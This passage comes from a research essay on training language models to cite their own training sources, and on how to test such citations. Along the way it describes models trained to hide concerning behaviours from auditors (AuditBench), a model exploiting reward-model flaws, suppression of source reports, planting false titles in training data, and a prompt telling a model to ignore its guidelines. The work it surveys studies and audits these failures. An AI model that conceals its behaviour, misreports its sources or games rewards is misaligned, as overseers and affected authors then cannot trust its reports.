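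Finally, developers have to filter data before training, but only a trained model can provide citations. A developer could train a small pilot model first and filter the data using its citations. But Rathi and Radford used medicine as their proxy because they couldn't afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities, and a pilot that hasn't learned the dangerous knowledge can't cite its source. It makes more sense to use one full-size model's citations to improve the filter for the next, since developers can reuse much of their data.

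### A first sieve inside the laboratory

Despite these problems, citations could be a quick way to find candidate documents that staff then check by other means. Suppose a developer has a full-size internal model that can cite its training documents. Staff ask it 5,000 questions about proxy subjects, with refusals switched off, and keep the ten most likely titles for each answer. That gives them at most 50,000 documents to review. A keyword list that flagged 8.42 percent of a corpus of 3.2 billion documents, the size of OLMo 2's, would give them about 270 million documents.

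The keyword list is meant to catch nearly all the hazardous documents, while the citations would miss most of them. The citations would be useful for finding documents that the keyword list missed, perhaps because the author used unusual terms or wrote in another language. Each of these could reveal a gap in the filter. Staff could read them, or have a classifier read them, and add the missing terms before the next training run.

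Reading a document shows whether it contains dangerous material, but not whether the model learned from it. To test that, the developer could fine-tune a filtered model on the cited documents and see whether its proxy scores rise more than they do after fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary biology text. The developer would have to test the documents in large groups, because the *Deep Ignorance* models learned little even from 300 million tokens. MAGIC could then rank the documents within a group, since it would only have to analyze a short fine-tuning run.

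The main alternative to this plan is a word search like OLMoTrace, which the developer may already have. Citations would improve on it only where the model had rephrased its source. Unless the developer has already trained a citing model for another reason, it would probably get more from spending the money on a better classifier.

No published study appears to have tested trained citations as a way to find hazardous documents. DebugLM comes closest, since one of its five datasets covered hazardous knowledge, but it names datasets rather than individual documents.

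Researchers could run a first test using the filtering code and unfiltered training data that O'Brien and colleagues released. They could train a model to cite documents from that data, ask it the WMDP-Bio questions, and count how many of the cited documents the filter would have removed. If the filter would have removed nearly all of them, the citations would add little to a keyword search. If it would have kept many, the researchers could fine-tune a model trained on filtered data on those documents to find out whether the filter had missed dangerous material or the citations were wrong.

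## Can training make a model's source reports misleading?

A model's citations can contain consistent errors that favour some sources over others. Unlike random errors, these don't cancel out as more reports are collected. *Training pressure* is the effect of any reward or set of examples on what a model writes, including what it writes about itself. It can cause consistent errors when a grader prefers certain pages, a developer labels only part of its data or wants some sources to stay unnamed, or outsiders plant false labels. The right kind of training can also make a model's reports about itself more accurate.

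### A grader that prefers famous pages

Suppose a developer tries to improve its model's citations by training the model on those a grader accepts. One question is when the Velmouth lighthouse opened. The model learned the year from a pamphlet, *Harbour Notes*. A famous encyclopedia gives the same year, but a removal test shows that it had no effect on the answer. The grader accepts the encyclopedia 90 percent of the time because the page is familiar and the year is easy to find. It accepts the pamphlet only 60 percent of the time because the only copy is a poor scan.

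At first the model cites the pamphlet 80 percent of the time. In each round, the developer trains it to produce the same mixture of citations as the grader accepted. This multiplies the odds of citing the encyclopedia by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so after n rounds

odds = 0.25 × 1.5ⁿ.

| Rounds of training | Cites the pamphlet | Cites the encyclopedia | Citations the grader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 66% |
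| 1 | 73% | 27% | 68% |
| 5 | 35% | 65% | 80% |
| 10 | 6% | 94% | 88% |

The model now almost never cites the document it learned from, although every document it cites supports the answer. The developer sees the acceptance rate rise from 66 to 88 percent and could easily conclude that the citations have improved. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights differently, but it also shifts citations toward whichever source earns more reward.

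Even if the grader accepted both pages equally often, the odds would stay at 0.25, and training would not make the model more likely to name the source it learned from.

Khan and Bhuyan tested the effect of training with rewards that didn't depend on citations. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. The reward depended on correct answers and, for the agent R-Search, also on its search steps. All four models answered the same questions from the same five passages, before and after Khan and Bhuyan pasted four words of each answer into an uncited passage. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the citation moved to that passage.

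| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from the original model by at most 4.3 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. R-Search did worse on all four sets, but only its 3-point rise on RAGTruth was significant. The study would probably have detected a change of 7 points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

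The agents normally run their own searches but could not do so here. That may be why Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52 percent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 percent for the original model. The agents had also trained on search data, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that data from the effect of reinforcement learning.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising a model during training whenever its citation follows the pasted words. This would at least train the citation directly. But in their test the words always came at the end of the passage, so a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore stray phrases there.

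### Labelling only the reliable sources

Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only reliable sources such as Wikipedia, which might suit a reader who just wants a dependable page. But if software also restricts the model to existing identifiers, the model has to cite a Wikipedia article for everything, including what it learned from a forum, a newspaper or a novel.

Suppose such a model answers 1,000 questions. It learned 200 of the answers from Wikipedia, 500 from other pages whose facts also appear in Wikipedia, and 300 from pages on topics Wikipedia doesn't cover. Even if the model always picks the best article, a scorer who checks whether the cited article supports the answer will accept 700 of its citations, but only 200 name the page it learned from. A count of its citations would suggest that it learned all 1,000 answers from Wikipedia.

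The developer could add an identifier that means "no labelled source" and train the model to use it on questions that only unlabelled documents answer. Using it would have to earn more reward than guessing. If a grader gives one point for an accepted citation and nothing for this identifier, the model earns more on average by guessing, even if only one guess in ten is accepted.

Labelling every document would not make citations fair either. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, the more facts a document contained, the less often its identifying code was among the ten the model rated most likely. Their documents were very short, but if the pattern holds for longer ones, a dense reference book would get less credit than a short page with a single fact.

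### Training a model not to name a source

A developer may have reasons to keep some sources out of its model's reports. If the model cites a novel that the developer took from a pirate library, the author has a lead for a lawsuit. A developer that pays authors per citation also saves money when the model cites them less. To suppress these sources, staff could write a few thousand example answers that decline to give a source or cite a different one, and train the model on them. They could also use preference training, which tunes a model on pairs of answers, and mark the answer that names the source as the worse one.

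The claim that developers train models to misreport their sources is conjecture, because a motive doesn't show that any company has done so. Courts have doubted developers' accounts of their training data, as when Meta disclosed only nine issues of a magazine, but lawyers rather than models write those accounts.

It is well documented, however, that training can stop a model from disclosing what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested their method on AuditBench, a set of 56 models built for such tests. Each model has one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's geopolitical interests, and was then trained not to admit it when asked.

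A developer might also have good reasons to keep its model from naming some sources, such as hazardous documents or pages with personal data. An outsider who sees a model decline to name a source can't tell whether the developer is protecting the public or itself.

### What a trained denial is worth

A model may also deny that it trained on a document. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) studies a similar kind of statement, tracing where models' claims about being conscious come from. It covers Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers published copies saved during training and much of the training data. Šekrst ran the same forty test items on 66 of these copies and on OLMo 2 after each later stage of training, collecting about 90,000 texts. Some items asked one question in five ways, for example directly, as part of a story about a chatbot, or after a statement that the model has no inner life.

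Šekrst also counted phrases in the training data. "As an AI language model" never appears in the 383 billion tokens of Pythia's pretraining data. It appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in a collection close to OLMo 2's pretraining data, or about 730 times in 2.6 trillion tokens. In the example conversations used for fine-tuning, it appears 2,664 times per billion tokens, or about 1,700 times in 0.65 billion. The number of copies is similar, but the phrase is far more frequent in the fine-tuning examples, where it appears in the assistant's own replies.

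Fine-tuning on these examples raised the share of OLMo 2's test outputs in which it referred to itself as an AI from 1.8 to 31.1 percent. Preference training then cut the share of its answers to direct questions in which it claimed an inner life from 25.2 to 12.4 percent.

The suppression depended on how the question was asked. When asked whether it was conscious, the finished model answered no in 23 of 25 attempts. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes in 19 of 25. The same instruction had produced only 3 yes answers after fine-tuning but before preference training. Removing the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak cut the finished model's references to itself as an AI from 33.8 to 5.2 percent.

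Šekrst sets two conditions for treating a model's statement about itself as evidence:

- Reference. The "I" in the statement must refer to the system that produced it.
- Causation. The state that the statement describes must have played a part in producing it. If the state had been different and the prompt the same, the statement should have been different too.

Before fine-tuning, the models failed the reference condition. Most of OLMo 2's first-person statements about being an AI were lines for a chatbot in a story. After fine-tuning, the models' answers changed with the wording of the prompt, and there was no evidence that the answers depended on any internal state. Šekrst concludes that the causation condition is unmet, though not disproved, and that trained denials are no better evidence than trained affirmations.

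The same conditions apply when someone asks a model whether it trained on *Harbour Notes* and it answers no. The reference condition fails if the model is repeating what another company's chatbot wrote about its own training. The causation condition fails if fine-tuning trained the model to give the same answer, whether yes or no, about every copyrighted work, because its answer would then not depend on whether it had trained on the pamphlet.

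Unlike a model's claims about whether it is conscious, its source reports can be checked, because a developer can look up whether a particular pamphlet is in the training data.

Šekrst's models have only 410 million to 1.4 billion weights, and larger models may do better. Šekrst cites an experiment by Lindsey (2025) that inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into Anthropic's Opus models. The models reported the concept about 20 percent of the time, with almost no false reports. This shows that a model's statements about itself can depend on its internal state, though not reliably.

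### False labels from outsiders

Citation training teaches a model to link a source's name to the text around it, whoever wrote that text. Khalifa and colleagues saw this by accident when their early models linked one document's identifying code to facts from the document next to it. An outsider could cause such errors deliberately by publishing pages that state a fact and then name a document that doesn't contain it. An author paid per citation would have a motive to do this, as would someone who wanted a model to attribute a false claim to a newspaper.

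Some source identifiers are easier to fake than others. Khalifa and colleagues put their codes between two special markers, and a developer could strip those markers from web pages before training. Titles are easier to fake because any page can mention one.

A few scattered pages with false titles would probably have little effect, since even genuine titles placed after every chunk of text produced few correct citations in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The risk is greater when a developer rewrites its training documents as questions and answers. If someone publishes a page under another document's title and the developer keeps that title, the developer's software will write questions that attribute the page's claims to the wrong source. Because the rewritten text is much longer than the original documents, the software could repeat the false title many times, as it does with genuine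 ones.

When a model reads its sources while answering, planted words can lead it to cite an irrelevant passage. In one version of their test, Khan and Bhuyan replaced a passage with one retrieved for an unrelated question and added four words from the model's answer. The original model cited this passage for the matching claim in 2 to 11 percent of cases, depending on the question set. Without the added words, the original model and the three agents cited it in only 17 of 7,625 cases. But the researchers could copy words from an answer they had already seen. Someone planting text in training data would have to guess what users will ask.

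### Training for accurate self-reports

Training can also improve a model's reports about itself if the reward depends on their accuracy. CREDIT did this for reports about information in the prompt, and other methods do it for reports about a model's misbehaviour or what fine-tuning changed.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a 2025 OpenAI method called confessions (Joglekar and colleagues), in which the model writes a separate confession after its main answer. The reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task, and the trained models rarely failed to report misbehaviour. The paper also describes a method that trains models to admit simple factual mistakes, which made them more likely to admit hidden objectives.

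A separate source report could use the same design to avoid the grader's preference for famous pages, but someone would still have to judge whether the report was honest. A grader can often check a confession against the answer it describes, but the answer doesn't show which document the model learned a fact from.

Training a model to confess changes the same weights that produce its answers, which might make the answers worse. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporting in an adapter, a set of extra weights that stays switched off while the model answers. For source reports, this would let a developer give auditors the adapter without changing the public model.

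Shenoy and colleagues also trained a single adapter, using several hundred versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They had fine-tuned each version to show a known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. The adapter makes each version describe its own behaviour. In a second stage, they trained it to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones.

On AuditBench, an AI agent that investigates models identified the hidden behaviour 59 percent of the time with the adapter, compared with 53 percent with the next best tool. Another model had learned dozens of ways to exploit the flaws of a *reward model*, the program that scores a model's answers during training. It reported 16 of 52 such behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. It never reported its overall aim of getting high scores.

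Three of the results suggest the method would be harder to apply to training documents. The adapter often reports behaviours a model doesn't have, usually ones from the adapter's own training examples. A source reporter trained this way might likewise wrongly name documents from its own training examples.

The adapter also works less well on what all versions of the model share. In tests of two behaviours, models reported them 22 and 26 percent of the time when fine-tuning had added them after the adapter's training, but 8 and 10 percent of the time when they were already in the original model. Whatever a model learned in pretraining is also shared by every version made from it.

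In a third test, the researchers fine-tuned models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter could get the models to report the effect of this training, that they would comply with harmful requests, but could not get them to mention the cipher used in the training data. The researchers explain that the cipher names appeared only in the users' messages, which the models had not learned to produce.

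Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways nobody planned. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to report such changes. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models from a public website and tested them on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. They then labeled each model as safer, riskier or unchanged in each category and trained the adapters on these labels.

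The table shows the accuracy of their own adapter, in percent, on models that were not in its training set. The last two columns cover categories that were also new to the adapter.

| Method | Qwen3-14B, familiar categories | Gemma 3 12B, familiar categories | Qwen3-14B, new categories | Gemma 3 12B, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
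| Asking the model without an adapter | 12.9 | 29.4 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal values | 66.4 | 50.9 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Adapter | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

Without the adapter, the models did worse than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. With it, they did better than always giving the most common answer, by 7 or 8 points in three of the four cases and by less than a point in the fourth. The classifier did better in some other comparisons, and Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that these scores alone don't show a clear advantage for self-reports. Still, the experiment suggests that researchers could train source reports by first measuring the effects of training and then teaching the model to report them.

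### Reports about a model that keeps changing

Developers keep training their models after teaching them to report on themselves, so an accurate report can go out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied this with Qwen3-8B in *Introspective Coupling*. One task gave the model a multiple-choice question with a hint and trained it to predict how its answer would change without the hint. The researchers took the correct predictions from the original model and never updated them, while a second part of the training discouraged the model from changing its behaviour.

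The behaviour drifted anyway, so for some questions the old predictions no longer matched what the model did. In those cases, its reports matched its current behaviour 79 percent of the time on the hint task, 82 percent on a task about moral judgements and 63 percent on one about refusals. Without the part that limited drift, the reports matched the original model better than the current one.

The researchers also varied how often the training labels matched the model's current behaviour. The reports tracked that behaviour when at least 70 percent of the labels matched it, but accuracy collapsed when 60 percent or fewer did. This threshold comes from one model and one task, so it may be different for source reports. If it is similar, labels based only on whether a document supports an answer could be too inaccurate to teach a model to report influence, because a document often supports an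 answer without having affected it.

In another test, the researchers also trained the model on made-up questions full of nonsense words, without teaching it to explain its answers to them. The model correctly predicted how removing the hint would change its answers 90.5 percent of the time on these questions and 79.8 percent of the time on similar questions it had never trained on.

This is encouraging for developers who want reports to survive later training, but in these tests the model was still learning to explain itself while it trained on the new material. The result may not hold if a developer finishes citation training before starting months of reinforcement learning. Like CREDIT, the tests covered only information in the prompt, not training documents.

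## What tests should source reports pass before anyone relies on them?

The usual citation scores measure only whether the cited documents support the answers. Training can raise those scores while making the model less likely to cite the documents it learned from. Better tests would start with cases where the true source is certain and progress to real answers, where it is uncertain. Each test in the table checks for a problem that the tests above it can miss.

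| Test | What a pass would show | Status for trained citation |
|---|---|---|
| Seeding: train the model on invented documents, then ask about them | It can name the source of a fact that it could have learned nowhere else | Researchers have run easy versions |
| Controls: leave some documents out and shuffle the identifiers | It isn't guessing from titles or subjects | Proposal, based on membership research |
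| Removal: retrain small models without the cited documents | The cited documents affected the answers | Proposal, based on tests of outside attribution |
| Comparison: run outside attribution on a random sample of real answers | The laboratory results hold in ordinary use | Proposal |
| Repeat: run the tests again after each round of later training | The reports survived that training | Proposal |

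### Invented documents with a known source

If a fact appears only in a document that the tester made up, a model that knows the fact must have learned it there. Khalifa and colleagues' biographies and the RepliQA documents already contain such facts. Both are easy tests, because almost every fact has a single source and nobody wrote documents to mislead the model.

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, built a harder collection called FakeWiki. Three language models wrote encyclopedia articles about people, places and events that don't exist, and 3,537 remained after software removed near-duplicates and titles that seemed to belong to something real. The researchers then added three kinds of companion text:

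- paraphrases that give the same facts in other words
- new articles that put the same facts in a different context
- look-alikes that keep the topic, the name and much of the wording but omit or change the facts needed to answer the questions.

The researchers continued pretraining nine open models on these texts, then asked the models short questions they had never seen. Some questions were plain, and others were set in a role-play, surrounded by irrelevant text or phrased indirectly. Separate ranking software then searched for the source of each answer. The best of eleven ordinary search methods put a correct source in its top ten for 55.7 percent of plain questions but only 12.0 percent of indirect ones. A ranker the researchers trained to reject look-alikes reached 77.2 percent on plain questions and 17.7 percent on indirect ones.

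The researchers did not ask the nine models to name their own sources. A developer could do that by giving every article, including the look-alikes, its own title and scoring the model's citations. Citing a look-alike would clearly be a false attribution, because the article resembles the right source but doesn't contain the answer. But any version that states the fact counts as correct in FakeWiki, so a good score would not show which version the model had learned from.

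Real facts also appear in many documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) published a benchmark in October that changes one property of the training data at a time. In one task, a 4-billion-weight model learns invented functions that each return one fixed value. The researchers varied the number of documents that teach each function from 1 to 50, changed the number of functions, and added distractors that copy the wording of the test question but describe a different function.

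They also tested only outside attribution. TRAK, a gradient-based method, found about 90 percent of the right documents when each function had one document, but less than 10 percent when each had 50. Adding distractors reduced its score almost to zero, while the number of functions mattered much less. Simple word search did well throughout because the invented names are distinctive, which Yu and colleagues count as a weakness of the benchmark.

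Repetition would affect a citing model differently. If 50 documents are correct sources, naming one of them is easier, but naming only one omits the other 49. Testers should therefore report false attributions and omissions separately at each level of repetition.

### Controls for guessing

A model could score well on invented documents by picking titles that sound like the question. To check for this, the tester writes twice as many documents as the test needs and randomly chooses which ones to give the developer for training. The list of sources the model may cite includes all the titles. If a question is about a document the model never trained on, the model should name no source. If it cites that document anyway, it is guessing from the title.

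In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used random insertion of this kind to study what models memorise. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and trained matching models without any insertions. The added text made up 0.08 percent of the smaller collection and the models lost no general ability, so seeding a training run need not damage the model.

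Shuffling the documents' identifiers before training is a stricter control. For example, the tester could give an article about the Velmouth lighthouse the title "Beekeeping for Beginners". When asked about the lighthouse, a model that has learned which title goes with the article will cite the beekeeping title, while a model that is guessing will cite a nautical one.

Random selection matters because membership tests often flag texts that merely resemble training data, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They describe how a defendant could discredit an auditor in court by demonstrating these errors.

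One remedy, from *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024), is to choose a planted text at random from a set of candidates. Suppose an author writes 100 versions of a fictitious footnote and publishes one at random. If a model later rates that version the most familiar, there is a 1 in 100 chance that this would happen by coincidence. She can run this test without the developer's help if she can get token probabilities, but the method doesn't help with books she has already published.

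### How many checks are enough?

Suppose a model names a false source in 5 percent of its citations. The chance that *n* independent checks find no error is

0.95ⁿ,

which is 5.1 percent for 58 checks and 4.8 percent for 59. A tester who checks 59 citations and finds no false attribution can therefore conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is below 5 percent. The same calculation requires 299 clean checks for a rate below 1 percent and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1 percent.

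Requiring a perfect score also fails many good models. A model with a true error rate of 1 percent would pass 59 checks without an error only 55 percent of the time. If the tester runs 181 checks and allows up to four errors, the conclusion is just as strong and the same model passes about 96 percent of the time. The tester has to set the number of checks in advance, because adding checks until the result looks good will eventually pass bad models.

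The checks must also be independent, so 59 checks need 59 different articles, even though FakeWiki has five questions per article. The result applies only to the kind of document and question sampled, so 59 clean checks on invented encyclopedia articles would be weak evidence that source reports about novels are reliable.

A model that never names a source would make no false attributions. To check for omissions, the tester therefore needs a second sample of questions whose source the model should have named.

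### Retraining without the cited documents

Passing the seeding test shows that the model can link a fact to a document that states it. To show that its citations track which documents influenced its answers, the tester has to remove documents. Zhou and colleagues' CREDIT did this with information in the prompt, but removing training documents requires retraining the model, so the test is practical only on small models.

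Yu and colleagues tested attribution methods with a procedure that could also test source reports. On an older fact-tracing benchmark, they removed the training documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much its factual accuracy fell, averaging over eight retraining runs to reduce the effect of chance. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 46 percent for the best method and 7 percent for the weakest standard method. A tester could do the same with the documents a model cites, and compare the drop with the effect of removing the same number of random documents.

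Seeded facts, which testers plant in the training data, make the results easier to interpret. If only one document states a fact, a model trained without that document should no longer give the answer. If three documents state it, the tester has to remove all three together. A model that cites one document just as confidently in both cases is naming a document that supports the answer, even if the developer claims it is naming the source the model learned from.

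Results from a model with a billion weights may not hold for a model hundreds of times larger, so the tester should repeat the experiment at several sizes and look for a trend. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) describes a possible way to avoid retraining, in which software uses calculations stored in advance to predict how a model would behave without a chosen part of its data.

### Checking real answers, and checking again

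Invented articles are tidier than the web, so the tester should also draw a random sample of answers the model has given to real users. The tester can use word search to check whether the cited document is in the training data and shares wording with the answer. The tester can then estimate how much the cited document influenced the answer, compared with random documents on the same subject.

Disagreement with an outside method doesn't prove that the model is wrong, because outside methods make mistakes too. EK-FAC, another gradient method, found only 45 percent of the right documents when 50 documents taught each function. A tester who relied on it could reject more than half of the correct citations. Testers should therefore run the seeding test on the outside method first.

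Yu and colleagues also improved these methods. Most methods use a gradient that is multiplied by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives the correct token, so the tokens that state a well-learned fact contribute almost no signal. Averaging over the whole document then dilutes that signal further. When the researchers removed the factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

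Agreement between a model and a search tool also needs careful interpretation, since both may choose a document because its words match the question. Testing both on the look-alikes in FakeWiki can show how often they make the same mistake.

Later training may weaken a model's links between facts and titles, just as Wei and colleagues found it can weaken a model's memory of inserted text. After each round of training, the tester should ask new questions about the same seeded documents, both normally and with software that forces the model to choose a title. If the model still chooses the right title when forced but no longer names the source in ordinary use, later training has suppressed the report without erasing the link.

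### Who runs the tests?

The developer must take part, because only it can add documents to the training run. But it has an interest in the result, so someone else should write the documents, keep the list of controls and withhold the questions until the model is final.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds this order of events into a cryptographic protocol. The developer first publishes a *commitment*, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that. The developer then runs the model on them and supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the auditor verify the score without seeing the weights. For the operations the prototype covers, producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The protocol measures how well a model predicts text,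 so someone would have to adapt it to score citations.

The tests require different kinds of access. For seeding and controls, the tester must be able to insert documents and question the model. Removal also requires the training code. For the comparison, the tester needs the corpus and the weights, or has to watch the developer run the search. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public data trust that would check developers' training records, but acknowledges that developers may hesitate to reveal them for commercial reasons.

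A developer could still cheat by recognising the invented articles and writing extra training text about them. Mixing in real, unpublished articles from newspapers or publishers would make this harder.

### Is the declared corpus the real one?

A model could pass every test above and still misreport its training data, because the developer's list of titles may omit some of it.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, named the problem of checking such a list *proof of training data*. Their method works as follows:

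1. Before training, the developer calculates a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint, of every document. Together the hashes determine the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character produces a different order.
2. The developer saves copies of the model during training and gives them to the verifier with the data and the code.
3. The verifier tests whether each copy predicts the data from the preceding stretch of training unusually well. Models briefly memorise text they have just trained on, so a false account of the data usually lacks this pattern.
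4. The verifier retrains suspicious stretches and compares the resulting weights with the saved copies.

The hashes matter because a developer might otherwise invent a training history. According to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), a successful forgery would give one model two valid records, one showing that it trained on certain examples and the other showing that it did not.

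Without the retraining, the checks take about 1.3 percent of the computation of the original training run if the verifier samples 1 percent of the data. In experiments on GPT-2 with 124 million weights, they detected a record that joined two separate training runs and records that claimed more data than the developer had used. The checks are much worse at detecting data the developer secretly added, since the verifier can't test whether the model memorised a text she doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore can't yet detect copyright violations. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist before training starts.

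*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses secret additions by recording training as it happens. The software writes a signed record of every update, with fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. It also replays a random 1 percent of the updates to check that the recorded data produce the recorded change. Outsiders can later ask whether the record includes a particular text. For a model with 2 billion weights, the software added at most 19 percent to training time and 11 percent to memory use. It almost always detected additions, deletions and substitutions large enough to poison a model.

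A single hidden book is harder to catch. Each update in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments covered 491,520 tokens, enough for several novels. If a developer hid a novel in one update, replaying 1 percent of updates would catch it about one time in a hundred. The system also depends on the developer being unable to tamper with the recording program, and Liu and Sharma have not tested it on models with more than about 2 billion weights.

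A cryptographic proof of every training update would remove the need to sample, but current methods are far too slow. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition model.

Even a complete proof would show only that the model was trained on a particular set of files. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that its proofs do not cover forged datasets. A developer could paraphrase pirated books, train a model on the paraphrases and truthfully prove that it used them. Someone still has to inspect the files and find out where they came from.

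### Pass marks for different uses

No regulator has set a standard for source reports. The marks below are suggestions, based on which error does more harm in each use.

| Use | Tests needed | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Lead for investigators | Seeding and controls | A right source among ten titles at least half the time, and far less often for the controls |
| Public transparency feature | All except removal | False attribution below 5 percent (no errors in 59 checks, or up to four in 181), with the omission rate published |
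| Evidence in a dispute | Seeding, controls, comparison and repeat, on works like the disputed one; removal if the claim concerns influence | False attribution below 1 percent (no errors in 299 checks), with an independent tester and a verified corpus |
| Safety decision | All five, removing documents in groups | Omission below 1 percent (all 299 seeded sources named), plus a search by outside methods |

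An investigator can tolerate wrong titles because she reads the documents before acting. Huang and colleagues' model would meet the seeding part of that standard on the RepliQA documents, but someone would still have to run the controls.

Current models fall far short of the standard for a public feature. A model that gets one citation in three right has a 1 in 243 chance of getting its first five right. Even a developer whose model meets the standard should label the cited page only as a source that supports the answer, because the standard doesn't require a removal test.

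Source reports used in a dispute need a higher pass mark, and the tests have to cover the model version and the kind of work involved. A good score on news articles wouldn't show that the model can correctly name a poem as a source.

For a safety decision, the dangerous error is a report that omits a source the model was trained on. Testers can check for such omissions without using hazardous text by planting documents in the training data. These documents cover only subjects the testers thought of, so even a perfect score would not justify relying on the model's citations alone.

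### Does a developer that can run these tests still need the reports?

A developer that has the training corpus, an influence index and the hardware for retraining can investigate the sources of an answer without asking the model, and this is the better choice for a few hundred questions.

Source reports are more useful to a service that answers millions of questions a day, because the developer can test a few hundred citations thoroughly and use the results to estimate how far to trust the rest, which nobody will check individually. The estimate applies only to the version tested and to similar questions, so the developer has to repeat the tests for each release.

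An author without access to the training corpus can't run the tests, but she could use a published error rate to judge whether a model's citation of her book as a training source is worth pursuing.
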